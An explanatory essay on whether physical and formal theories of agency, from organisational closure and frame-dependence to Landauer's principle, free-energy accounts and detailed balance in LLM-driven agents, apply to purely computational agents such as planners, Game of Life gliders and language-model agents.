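# Which Theories of Agency Apply to Purely Computational Agents

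## What is a purely computational agent, and when does a theory of agency apply to it?

In biology, philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms. Animals are the standard examples. Many theories of what makes them agents draw on physics and physiology. Organisms take in energy, hold their temperature steady, repair their own membranes, and die if they stop. Other theories, from economics and computer science, describe an agent through its beliefs, preferences and choices, with no reference to matter.

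A purely computational agent is a candidate agent specified entirely by its states and update rules, regardless of the hardware that runs it. Examples include a route-planning program and a moving pattern in a simulated grid of cells. The definition leaves open whether any of these candidates is actually an agent. A theory that defines agents by their metabolism seems to exclude them all. But many physical theories of agency rely on notions such as entropy or self-maintenance, which also have mathematical versions that a program might satisfy, so it is much less clear whether those theories apply.

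### Programs, runs and hardware

In ordinary speech, "program" can mean three different things. In the strict sense, a program is an abstract rule that determines the next state from the current state and an input. A run is the sequence of states the rule generates from one starting state and one series of inputs. Hardware is the physical device that carries out the run. When two phones play separate games with the same chess program, there is one program, but there are two runs and two machines. If a phone saves a game and a laptop resumes it, one run has used two machines.

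A claim about agency can be about the program, a particular run of it, or the hardware, and each kind of claim needs different evidence. "It would take the other corridor if this one were blocked" is about the program, because it covers runs that may never happen. "It turned left to avoid the wall" is about a run, as is any claim about memory or persistence. Claims about energy, heat or physical repair are about the hardware. Arguments go wrong when they confuse these levels, for instance by concluding that a program has needs because the computer running it needs electricity.

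Philosophers disagree about how fundamental the distinction between software and hardware is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports James Moor's view that every program has some physical realisation, even if only on a sheet of paper, so the distinction is merely practical. Nurbay Irmak holds that software is an abstract artefact that begins to exist at some time and can cease to exist, but has no location. On either view, the rule and the machine can be described separately, which is all the distinction requires here.

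It is harder to say when a machine runs a given program. On the most permissive account, it does so if some mapping exists from its physical states to the program's computational states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. If its successive temperatures are labeled 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock counts as computing the output of a device that keeps flipping a bit. By the same standard, a rock could run an agent. Stricter accounts require the mapping to hold in circumstances that did not arise. The rock fails this requirement because at the same temperature in the evening it would cool instead of warming.

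Large language models (LLMs), neural networks that produce text one fragment at a time, add more levels. *AI Identity* (2026) separates the model (the trained weights), the configured agent (a model with a particular prompt, persona and set of tools) and the workload (one running process), and notes that one configured agent may run as thousands of workloads at once. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. This entity is bound to the memory of one conversation, which makes it close to a run.

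Even a single conversation may be too coarse a unit for identifying an agent. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that resumed a conversation in an apparently appropriate way but identified themselves as the underlying model and no longer as the persona they had been given. The experiments cover one model family and one deployment, but a single case is enough to show that an unbroken conversation does not guarantee an unchanged agent.

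### The conditions for agency, tried on a thermostat

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) propose three conditions as jointly necessary and sufficient for agency. The system must define itself as an individual distinct from its surroundings, be an active source of its interaction with them, and regulate that interaction by its own norms. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but no norm regulates the tremor, so it is not an action. A kitten has a norm because its body must stay warm, but when its mother warms it, the mother is the one acting. On this account, life is sufficient but not necessary for agency. The three conditions rest on a requirement that the system's processes sustain one another, known as organisational closure.

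*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) divides the last condition into having a goal and adjusting behaviour to it. The four conditions are then a boundary, a source of action, a goal and adjustment to that goal. This version suits programs better, because a program can store a goal without responding to its inputs. Even an ordinary thermostat, which switches the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature, shows how hard each condition is to apply.

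If an agent only needs a boundary that an observer can draw, a thermostat trivially qualifies. The observer could draw the boundary around the plastic box on the wall, include the boiler, or leave out the temperature sensor and count only the switching rule. Barandiaran and colleagues would accept none of these boundaries, because they require a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity, as a cell does when it builds its membrane. A thermostat does not do this, so it fails their requirement.

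Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on what a source is. The heat comes from the boiler, and a cold room triggers the switch. Energy is a poor guide anyway, as Barandiaran and colleagues point out, since a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Their own proposal is that an agent modulates its coupling with the environment. In simplified notation, let S be the state of the system and E that of the environment:

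dS/dt = F(S, E), dE/dt = G(S, E), Δp = H(S)

The first two equations are symmetrical because each side influences the other. The asymmetry comes from the third, in which the system at certain times changes a parameter p that governs the coupling. A diver does this by stepping off a cliff, after which gravity takes over. If p stands for "heating on or off", the thermostat also meets this condition. But a modeller could equally treat the heating as another variable in E, which removes the third equation and the asymmetry. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that this is often the modeller's choice.

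The thermostat's norm is the temperature on its dial, which its owner set. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only satisfies norms imposed from outside should not serve as a model of agency. Nothing happens to the thermostat if the room stays cold. But if the norm need not be the system's own, goals become too easy to attribute. Abel and colleagues observe that even a broken thermostat, stuck on an output of 20 degrees, can be credited with the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.

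Finally, "adjustment" can be read in at least three ways. A thermostat adjusts if its output only has to change with its input, but not if its rule has to change, because that rule is fixed. *Defining Agency* requires an adaptive change to help maintain the processes that make up the system, and warming a room does not do that for a thermostat.

Abel and colleagues conclude that attributing agency always depends on a reference frame, meaning the prior choices of boundary, variables and standards. Barandiaran and colleagues hoped for a definition that one could apply almost automatically to a bare mathematical model, but they admit that theirs is not yet complete.

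### Four computational cases

Unlike the thermostat, which is a physical object, four other cases are specified without any physics. They differ enough from one another to distinguish between the theories.

The grid-world planner is a program that moves a marker on a board of squares, some of them walls and one of them a goal. It keeps a map, tries out sequences of moves on copies of the map, then carries out the shortest route it finds. On some definitions, this is close to a standard example of an agent. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require an agent to build a model of its world, use the model to evaluate alternative actions, and reliably perform the best one. A planner that draws its own map from what it observes can do all three, while a thermostat does none. However, the planner fails the same requirement in *Defining Agency* that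 the thermostat failed, because its goal comes from its programmer.

A glider is a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule) that the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. After four steps, the glider reappears one square further along a diagonal, so the pattern moves while the cells stay in place. It resembles an organism because it keeps its form and a collision can destroy it, but it has no stored goal and no part that one could single out as a sensor.

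An LLM-driven agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model to choose its next step, carries out the step, and adds the result to the text for the next call. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) note that a trained model keeps no trace of what it processes, except through text that is fed back as input. Engineers add stored memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and other agents to consult. Barandiaran and Almendros find that an LLM fails the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fails interactional asymmetry. They also grant that a philosopher who defines the mind by its processing of representations can comfortably call an LLM an agent. The surrounding loop helps mostly with asymmetry, since a program on a timer can begin an action with no user present. It does not obviously supply any norm beyond those that people wrote into the prompt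 or trained into the weights.

A source-reading program plays a game against another program and receives the other's code before it moves. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A simple player cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. It runs once and halts. It has no location and nothing to keep alive, and the same program may play both sides. A theory of rational choice applies to this program much more readily than any theory that ties agency to persistence.

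### Four tests of whether a theory carries over

Whether a theory of agency applies to purely computational agents is four separate questions, and a theory can do well on some and badly on others.

One test of whether a theory of agency applies to a purely computational agent is whether the theory's terms are defined for it. Barandiaran and colleagues criticize much of the literature for defining agency with words like "perception" and "action" that themselves need defining. The problem is worse in software, where some physical terms have no established meaning. For example, nobody can measure the temperature of a glider in the Game of Life. A theorist can define a computational stand-in for temperature, but results about physical temperature do not automatically apply to it.

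Whether a theory applies to a computational agent depends partly on whether the theory's assumptions hold. A formula will usually return a number even when they don't. Statistical measures of influence, for example, typically assume that the data's statistical properties stay the same over time and that interactions are only weakly non-linear. A Game of Life run that starts with many cells changing and ends with a few static blocks violates the first assumption, and the game's threshold rule fits the second poorly.

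A theory of agency should separate agents from non-agents. It can fail to do so by counting every system as an agent. Abel and colleagues cite a result from inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, that a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. Requiring only that a system's behaviour be consistent with some goal therefore excludes nothing. A theory can also fail by rejecting all programs because none of them has a metabolism, since it then cannot distinguish the planner from a program that prints the date.

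Describing a system as having a goal is useful if it explains something that a plainer description does not. "It switches on below 20 degrees" already predicts everything a thermostat does, so mentioning a goal adds nothing. But if a planner moves a marker across a map to a goal square, someone who knows only the map and the goal square can predict how the marker's route will change when a wall moves, without reading the code. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this kind of usefulness the criterion for treating a system as having beliefs and desires.

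### Probability and information

Several of the theories use a small stock of mathematical terms. A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a number from 0 to 1, with a total of 1; a fair coin gives heads and tails ½ each. Shannon entropy is the average uncertainty of a distribution:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess.

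Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If a sensor reports a fair coin flip correctly nine times in ten, and is equally likely to be wrong about heads and tails, then reading it reduces the uncertainty about the flip from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits. The report and the flip therefore share about 0.53 bits.

In a Markov process, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. In snakes and ladders, for example, the route a counter took to its present square doesn't affect where it is likely to go next. The whole grid in the Game of Life is a Markov process in which every probability is 0 or 1. A single cell considered alone generally isn't a Markov process, because its next state also depends on its neighbours.

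A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that chooses actions without fully observing the state. It specifies states, actions, the probabilities with which actions change states, observations that give only partial information about the state, and rewards. For example, a robot in a corridor of identical doors can see that it is at a door but not which one. If it is equally likely to be at any of eight doors, its uncertainty is three bits. An observation that leaves two equally likely doors reduces its uncertainty to one bit.

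Such numbers require a source of probability. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) names two: components that behave randomly, and an observer who ignores some of the details. The Game of Life has no random components, so a glider on a fully known grid has zero entropy at every step. To get a nonzero entropy, someone has to choose a distribution over starting grids or decide which cells to ignore.

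### Two words with double meanings

"Entropy" also names a physical quantity, thermodynamic entropy, which is a property of a material system such as a gas or a memory chip and is usually measured in joules per kelvin. The result of a fair coin toss stored on a chip has one bit of Shannon entropy for someone who has not seen it, regardless of the chip's material or temperature, whereas the chip's thermodynamic entropy depends on both.

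"Free energy" is easier to misread, because it has one physical meaning and at least two statistical ones. Thermodynamic free energy is the energy a physical system can turn into work. At constant temperature and volume it is F = E − TS, where E is total energy, T temperature and S thermodynamic entropy. Gottwald and Braun attribute the shared name to the quantities having the same form, which is some "energy" plus or minus a constant times some "entropy".

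In one statistical use, the "energy" can be any quantity of interest, even the number of dots on a die, so the calculation need not involve physical energy. Minimising the average number of dots minus H/β, where H is the entropy of the distribution and β is a positive constant, gives a probability for each of the six faces. A large β puts nearly all the probability on the face with one dot, and a β near zero makes the faces almost equally likely.

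The other statistical use is variational free energy, an upper bound on how improbable an observation is under a model. For an observation x, hidden causes z, a model p and a guess q about the causes, it is

F(q) = Σ q(z) log [q(z) / p(x, z)] ≥ −log p(x)

with the sum running over the possible causes. The two sides are equal when the guess matches the exact probabilities of the causes given the observation. A program can compute this quantity on any machine, and the result does not reveal how much power the machine draws.

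Gottwald and Braun regard the statistical notions as only vaguely inspired by the physical one. Karl Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) draws a closer connection but also distinguishes the quantities. Thermodynamic free energy is an average over an ensemble of particles, while variational free energy belongs to a single particle. The paper relates the two at a nonequilibrium steady state, in which a system's overall statistics stay constant although it never reaches equilibrium. Anyone applying this link to a program would have to show that the program has such a state and identify what corresponds to thermodynamic energy in it.

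## Does the energy cost of computing tell us anything about agency?

Running a program on a physical machine turns electrical energy into heat. If each piece of reasoning required a fixed minimum amount of energy, anyone who knew what a purely computational agent computed would also know the least energy it needed, and theories that tie agency to energy could apply to software on that basis. Physicists have studied this minimum since the 1960s. Some operations do have one, but it depends on more than what the program does.

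### Erasing a bit, and avoiding erasure

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that the operations with an unavoidable price are those that destroy information. Take a memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a machine that sets it to 0 in either case. The cell starts with one bit of Shannon entropy and ends with none. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so at least as much entropy must appear in the surroundings, usually as heat. The minimum heat is

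Q = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, a warm room, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the cell holds 0 nine times in ten, its entropy is only 0.47 bits and the minimum falls to about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Clearing a cell that certainly holds 0 costs nothing.

Energy released as heat can sometimes be recovered. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, give the example of a single particle in a cylinder, where the top half stands for 1 and the bottom half for 0. A piston that pushes the particle into the bottom half erases the bit. Letting the cylinder expand again recovers all the work if the piston moved slowly enough, but some of the work is permanently lost if it moved fast. Physicists measure this loss as entropy production, the increase in the total entropy of the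 machine and its surroundings.

Most ordinary computing steps destroy information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four inputs, so an output of 0 doesn't reveal which of the three it received. Landauer therefore expected real computations to dissipate energy at almost every step. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that they need not. He converted an arbitrary Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, into one that computes the same function in steps that can all be undone. The converted machine keeps a record of its history, so it never has to erase anything, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the energy it dissipates. The memory needed for the record can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Without energy to push it forwards, the machine would also wander back and forth, and would need on the order of t² moves to get through t steps.

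The same input-output behaviour can therefore require different amounts of energy. An ordinary version of the grid-world planner dissipates energy for every bit it erases, while a reversible version could find the same route without erasing any, but its memory would fill up. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* that the saving applies to a single run. Over a complete cycle, in which a new input overwrites the old one, some dissipation is unavoidable. A planner that runs indefinitely in a finite memory must therefore dissipate some energy, and the amount depends on its inputs and the machine's design.

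### Costs that depend on the machine's design

Wolpert and colleagues consider Landauer's bound almost useless for analysing real computers. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that translate genetic code into protein, come within about a factor of ten of it, but artificial computers use many orders of magnitude more. Landauer's bound assumes that engineers may use any physical process at all, however slow. Stochastic thermodynamics, a branch of physics that has grown up over the past few decades, covers systems that change quickly and far from equilibrium. Its central quantity is the entropy production

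σ = ΔS + Q/kT

where ΔS is the change in the machine's entropy and Q is the heat it releases. Landauer's bound corresponds to σ = 0, and practical constraints keep real machines above it.

Speed is one such constraint, because the minimum entropy production rises as the time allowed gets shorter. Another is the division of a machine into parts. A gate that erases its copy of a bit has to release heat even if another part of the machine still holds a copy, because the gate has no access to it. A third comes from the electronic clock that makes a digital computer repeat the same physical process on every cycle. Any such process wastes least for one particular distribution q over its starting states. If the actual distribution is p, the extra waste is

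mismatch cost = D(p‖q) − D(p′‖q′)

where D measures how much two distributions differ and p′ and q′ are the distributions after the step. As a computation proceeds, p changes but the hardware keeps q fixed, so the two cannot go on matching. Yadav, Caravelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Mismatch cost of computing*, derive this cost for circuits of logic gates and for a simplified microprocessor. Their formula separates the program from the machine. The program determines how p turns into p′, while the physics of the machine determines q and whatever waste remains when p and q match.

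Two circuits that compute the same function can have different minimum energy costs. *Minimal Thermodynamic Cost of Computing with Circuits* (Yadav, Yousef and Wolpert, 2025) compares two circuits that add binary numbers. One carries digits from column to column, and the other works out the carries in advance, which is faster. For longer numbers, the slower circuit had the lower mismatch cost.

Condon and colleagues calculated a more extreme case exactly, in which a circuit checks whether 1,024 random bits are all 1. The circuit can combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, forming a tree with ten layers. Or it can go through the bits one at a time in a chain of 1,023 gates. Clearing the inputs releases about 1,024 bits' worth of heat in either circuit. Beyond that, the formulas give an entropy production of about 506 bits for the tree and 2.2 bits for the chain.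 The tree has to erase 512 intermediate results that are each 1 a quarter of the time. In the chain, only one intermediate result is that uncertain. Each later one is half as likely to be 1 as the one before, so almost all of them are nearly certain to be 0, and erasing them adds very little to the total.

These figures assume perfectly tuned gates that work infinitely slowly, so no existing chip comes close. But they show that, even in principle, the function a circuit computes doesn't determine how much energy the circuit needs. A planner that had to check 1,024 conditions before each move would choose the same moves with either circuit.

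### Memory that does not help prediction

In *The thermodynamics of prediction*, Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012) linked wasted energy to prediction, which is closer to cognition. They consider a small physical system, such as a molecule, in contact with a heat bath (surroundings at a constant temperature T). The system's energy E(s, x) depends on its state s and on a changing signal x. In each round, the signal first changes from xₜ to xₜ₊₁ while the state stays the same, which does work on the system. Then the system relaxes into a new state and exchanges heat with the bath.

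The state carries some information about the signal. The system's memory, I_mem, is the mutual information between its state and the present signal. Its predictive information, I_pred, is the mutual information between the same state and the next signal. The average work lost while the signal changes, W_diss, then satisfies

W_diss / kT = I_mem − I_pred

with information in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The derivation is short. The lost work is the work done on the system minus the rise in its thermodynamic free energy, extended to systems out of equilibrium. This quantity is the average energy minus kT times the uncertainty about s for someone who knows the signal. While the signal changes, the work done equals the rise in average energy, so the energy terms cancel. What remains is kT times the rise in uncertainty about s, and since s has not moved, that rise equals the drop in mutual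 information.

Suppose a molecular sensor stores a two-valued signal almost perfectly. If the signal is a fresh coin toss each round, the stored bit is useless for predicting the next one, and the sensor loses about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K each time the signal is redrawn. If the signal switches only one time in ten, the stored bit gives 0.53 bits of information about the next value, and the loss falls to about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Relaxation adds losses, so over many rounds the useless information gives a lower bound on the total loss. Still and colleagues conclude that a system with memory must be predictive to reach the greatest possible energy efficiency.

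An efficient system need not be an agent. A stone unaffected by the signal has no memory of it, so it wastes nothing by this measure. A good predictor need not be efficient either. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) describes a model of chemical receptors in which the response that best predicts the distant future can also dissipate the most energy.

The theorem also leaves out much of what an agent does, because Still and colleagues assume that the system never influences the signal. An agent acts on its surroundings and so changes what it will observe next. The planner could satisfy the assumption only while it watched a moving wall without moving its marker.

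Even then, the result would not give the computer's energy loss. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) explains that the derivation needs a constant temperature, an energy function and a relaxation step that lowers the system's thermodynamic free energy. One can calculate how much the planner's map reveals about the wall's present position and about its next one, and call the difference useless memory. But a memory chip's energy does not normally depend on whether its contents match the simulated wall's position. In that case, the difference may still be a useful statistic about the program, but the theorem does not connect it to heat.

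### Dissipative adaptation

The physicist Jeremy England proposed that dissipation could explain how lifelike organisation arises. His hypothesis, dissipative adaptation, concerns matter continually driven by an outside energy source, such as particles in an oscillating field. Some arrangements absorb more work from the drive than others, which helps the particles cross energy barriers into new arrangements. When the particles release this energy as heat, the change becomes hard to reverse. Over time, the matter can drift towards arrangements that look well suited to the drive, without any selection among reproducing organisms.

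The quantitative version compares the probabilities of a system ending up in different arrangements, which depend on how much energy each arrangement has, how easily the system can get from one to another, and how much work it dissipates on the way. Other things being equal, an arrangement is more likely if the system dissipated more work in reaching it. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) argues that this is compatible with the idea that adapted systems waste little energy, despite the apparent conflict, and that the second law itself can favour efficient structures.

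The hypothesis may well be right about how order can arise in driven matter, but it does not single out agents. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, notes that crystals, hurricanes and flames also build or maintain local order, and few people would call them intelligent. The hypothesis explains even less about programs. A glider in the Game of Life keeps its form because of the update rule. The chip running it absorbs work and gives off heat, but its atoms do not rearrange into a structure better suited to gliders.

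### Definitions that count joules

Several recent proposals define or measure intelligence partly in terms of energy. The measures Djordjevic surveys include bits of learned structure per joule, control over future observations per joule, and a ratio of power to a behavioural test score. Djordjevic objects that none of these explicitly targets useful internal structure, and proposes measuring the useful information a system gains per unit of work it dissipates while learning. Useful information means information about whatever matters for the system's survival or goal.

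A small example compares three learners. In each of eight rounds, one bit determines the right action and another bit is irrelevant. The first learner stores only the relevant bit, the second stores both, and the third stores only the irrelevant one. Djordjevic counts two erasures per round for each one-bit learner and three for the learner that stores both, so each one-bit learner makes 16 erasures in total and the other makes 24. The first learner gains 1/16 of a bit of useful information per erasure, the second gains 1/24, and the third gains none.

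The erasure counts come from an assumed design, and Bennett's result means a different design could lower them. In the example, the best learner and the useless one also dissipate exactly the same amount of energy, so energy by itself can tell us little. They differ in the choice of which bit matters, and Djordjevic acknowledges that physics alone does not supply that choice.

Caraffa (2026), in *BEDS*, defines a kind of inference that has to go on continuously. The system holds an estimate whose precision decays at a rate γ unless new observations restore it. Caraffa charges each observation at least the Landauer price of the information it provides, and concludes that holding a belief takes a power of at least γkT/2. Caraffa's own equations do not quite support this. If r is the precision of one observation divided by the precision to be maintained, the minimum power is

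P = (γkT/2) × ln(1 + r)/r

which approaches γkT/2 only for frequent, weak observations. With r = 1 it is about 31 per cent lower.

A more basic problem for software is that the framework assumes the decay. A program can store an estimate in error-corrected memory, where it hardly degrades. A program that tracks a moving object may lower its confidence between observations, but its code sets that rate based on how fast the object is assumed to move, and the rate does not determine how much heat the chip gives off. Caraffa accepts part of this, writing that trained models with frozen weights do not face the trade-off during inference. The framework describes a real problem for brains and sensor networks, but it does not cover every system that holds beliefs.

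### One program on two machines

Suppose the planner runs on an old desktop computer and a new phone, with the same map and starting square. The desktop uses 5 joules per move and the phone uses 0.05. On both machines the planner evaluates the same routes, rejects the same dead ends and turns left at the same junction. A measure of intelligence per joule would rate the phone's planner a hundred times higher, but if the planner's goal explains the left turn on one machine, it explains it equally well on the other.

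Djordjevic's proposal can handle this case because it treats capability and efficiency separately. Capability, the share of environments in which the system succeeds, is the same on both machines, and only efficiency can differ. But then energy plays no part in the theory's account of what the planner can achieve.

One objection is that "the same program" depends on how an observer translates the hardware's physical states into logical ones, as with the rock in the morning sun. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) shows that one physical system can often count as performing infinitely many different computations. This is a serious difficulty for brains and turbulent fluids, but it matters much less for the desktop and the phone, because their designers fixed the translation in advance.

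Someone could hold that the agent is the physical machine, so that the desktop and the phone are two agents with different physical properties. The argument cannot refute this view, and some versions of the free energy principle encourage it by requiring an agent's own physics to carry out its inference. But its defenders have to explain what the energy difference adds to an account of the planner's choices, which are identical on both machines.

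The argument requires an environment that stays the same while the program computes. In the grid world, time advances only when the planner moves, so a slow machine does not change the result. If the same program steers a car, a late decision may be a different action with a different result. Energy use can also affect choices, for example if the program reads the battery level and takes shorter routes when it is low. The choice then depends on the reading, because a copy that runs on mains power will take the same shorter routes if an engineer feeds it the same readings.

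### A limit is not yet a definition

Every program that runs does so on a physical substrate, where energy limits what it can do. At 300 K, one watt allows at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures of random bits per second. A planner that faced 100 successive choices between left and right, and checked every possible route, would have to check about 10³⁰ routes. Erasing one random bit per route would take at least 3.6 billion joules, or roughly a megawatt-hour, and every ten further choices would multiply the energy required by about a thousand. Reversible computing could reduce the number of erasures, but it would need more memory or more time. Energy is therefore one good reason to expect that real agents will use shortcuts instead of exhaustive search, and that agents that must react quickly will waste more energy.

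These limits apply to agents and to everything else that computes. Erasing a random bit from a disk takes the same minimum energy whether the bit was part of a plan or a discarded photograph. A program that prints the date also needs power, and on a badly designed machine it may use more than a program that plans. We therefore can't identify the planner by how much energy it uses.

Energy could still have a place in a definition of agency if the definition considered how a system regulates its supply. A robot that returns to its charger before its battery runs out is regulating something its own operation depends on, which a flame does not do. But the definition would then depend on the regulation, and a simulated robot can regulate a simulated battery whose level is unrelated to the electricity the computer uses.

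## What is left of thermodynamics when there is no heat?

Some theories use the mathematics of thermodynamics without the energy. They describe a program's choices with equations that physicists use for a gas settling into equilibrium. Nobody has to measure the hardware to solve these equations, so it doesn't matter that the same program can run on machines with very different energy needs. But in physics, a thermometer gives the word "temperature" a meaning outside the equations, and anyone who applies the word to software has to supply that meaning some other way.

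### Trading utility against effort

Standard decision theory assumes that an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, however hard that action is to find. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, add a price for deciding. The agent starts with a default policy p₀, the probabilities with which it would act if it did not evaluate its options. It then moves to the policy p that maximises

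Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log [p(a)/p₀(a)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the divergence of p from the default, and a larger β makes divergence cheaper. The best policy is

p(a) = p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a robot can turn left, with utility 1, or right, with utility 0, and by default does each with equal probability. At β = 1 the weights are e and 1, so it turns left with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. At β = 5 the probability is 0.99. Acting partly at random is optimal here. At β = 1, the 0.73 policy has an expected utility of 0.73 and a penalty of 0.11 for departing from the default, which leaves 0.62. Always turning left would bring a penalty of 0.69 and leave 0.31, while keeping the default would leave 0.5. As β approaches zero the robot follows its default, and as β grows without limit it becomes the perfect maximiser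 of standard theory.

The logarithm has a physical origin. Confining a single gas molecule to a fraction p of its box, at constant temperature, takes work of at least −kT ln p, which is Landauer's principle in another form. Ortega and Braun then replace the molecule with a coin, a door and a train. Setting each to a chosen position fixes the same amount of information, but the effort required per unit of information differs. Finally, they drop physical devices and assume only that the effort of narrowing down the possibilities depends on probability, adds up over successive steps, and is higher for less probable results. Any measure of effort that meets these conditions must equal −(1/β) log p. Its unit can be "dollars, time or any arbitrary scale of effort", so the formula also applies to programs.

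### Why β is not a temperature

β appears where the corresponding formula in physics has 1/kT, but that does not make it an inverse temperature. If we multiply the robot's utilities by 100 and divide β by 100, every choice probability stays the same, so a value of β means nothing until we choose a unit of utility. The number for kT also changes when a physicist switches from joules to calories, but the temperature itself does not, and a thermometer can measure it. Two bodies in contact will come to share the same temperature, while two programs that exchange messages have no general tendency to end up with the same β.

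For a program, β can instead stand for an amount of search. Suppose the robot draws actions at random from its default policy and keeps the best one so far. It finds the left turn with probability 0.75 within two draws and 0.99 within seven. These probabilities are close to the results for β = 1 and β = 5. Ortega and Braun prove that the two kinds of distribution converge as β and the number of draws increase together, though in that limit both put nearly all their probability on the best action.

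This reading also avoids a regress. An agent that calculated the ideal trade-off between utility and effort would face a harder problem than one that ignored effort. The sampling robot doesn't calculate this trade-off. It stops when its time runs out, and an observer uses the formula to describe the result.

However, divergence is a crude measure of computing effort. If the grid-world planner checks thousands of routes and then takes the step it would have taken by default, the divergence is zero. A lookup table can produce a large divergence with very little computation, by returning an action that was very improbable by default. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) instead penalizes an agent directly for its observations, actions, computing steps and memory. This is closer to measuring the resources a program actually uses, but it requires a separate penalty for each resource, and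 the simple formula for p no longer applies.

The formula fits some language models particularly well. When developers train a model on rewards, they often penalise it for drifting from the original model. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (Song and Zhu, 2026) explains that the ideal result of such training follows Ortega and Braun's formula. The original model supplies p₀, and β is the scale of the rewards divided by the weight of the penalty. Doubling both the rewards and the penalty weight leaves the ideal result unchanged, so β is a training setting.

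Song and Zhu trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to choose which of eight safety tests to run next and, in another task, to move between twelve checkpoints in a physics problem. They used the formula to predict how much training would change the probability of each choice, given the original probabilities and the rewards. The predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics problem. They required one fitted number per task because training stopped short of the ideal. After eight rounds on the safety tests, β should have been about 21, but the model behaved as if it were about 7.

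These predictions were a real test because Song and Zhu chose the rewards in advance. If an observer can choose the utilities afterwards, setting U(a) = (1/β) log [p(a)/p₀(a)] reproduces any policy exactly, as long as the default gives every action some probability. The formula alone therefore cannot distinguish agents from anything else that behaves with stable probabilities.

### Detailed balance in LLM-driven agents

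Another approach looks for a thermodynamic pattern in behaviour without assuming any utilities. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents*, treat an LLM-driven agent as a system that jumps between states, and ask whether it satisfies detailed balance. This is the condition that, in the long run, each transition between two states occurs as often as its reverse. Where transitions run in both directions, it holds if we can give each state f a number V(f), its potential, such that

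log [T(f→g) / T(g→f)] = V(f) − V(g)

where T(f→g) is the probability of moving from f to g. The potential works like height in a landscape. If f is one unit higher than g, the move down from f to g is about 2.7 times as probable as the move back up.

Song and colleagues estimate the heights by minimising a sum over the observed transitions that penalises uphill moves. They also use a test that needs no fitted heights. For three states f, g and h, they multiply the transition probabilities along the loop f→g→h→f and compare the product with that for the opposite direction. If a potential exists, the height differences around the loop cancel, and the two products are equal.

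In one experiment, the states were words such as ATTITUDE, whose letters add up to 100 when A counts as 1 and Z as 26. The agent showed a language model one such word, asked for another, and used the answer as the next state. Song and colleagues ran about 20,000 generations each with GPT-5 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude and Gemini soon settled on a few words. In a separate check with 100 different starting words, 89 of Claude's runs and 99 of Gemini's reached ATTITUDE within ten steps. GPT-5 nano explored 645 words, and across 140 triplets the two directions around the loop agreed within measurement error.

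A potential can be calculated from Claude's transition counts. All 3,500 generations that started from PERSONAL led to ATTITUDE, but only 31 of the 3,542 that started from ATTITUDE led to PERSONAL. The logarithm of the ratio between these rates is 4.7, so PERSONAL's potential is 4.7 units higher than ATTITUDE's. However, only three pairs of Claude's words had transitions in both directions, and all three included ATTITUDE. A network like this has no loops, so a potential exists whatever the counts are. Claude's results therefore show a strong attraction to ATTITUDE but do not test detailed balance.

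The other main experiment used a program that searches for a mathematical formula to fit a dataset. A language model reads an existing formula and proposes new ones, and an evaluator scores them. Ten runs produced 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas. Differences in potential correlated at 0.92 with the logarithms of the transition ratios. The loop test on 620 triplets was also roughly consistent with detailed balance.

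Because fitting a potential produces some correlation even in random data, Song and colleagues compared each result with two artificial versions of the same data. In the shuffled version, each transition leads to a randomly chosen state. The ideal version comes from a simulated agent that satisfies detailed balance exactly.

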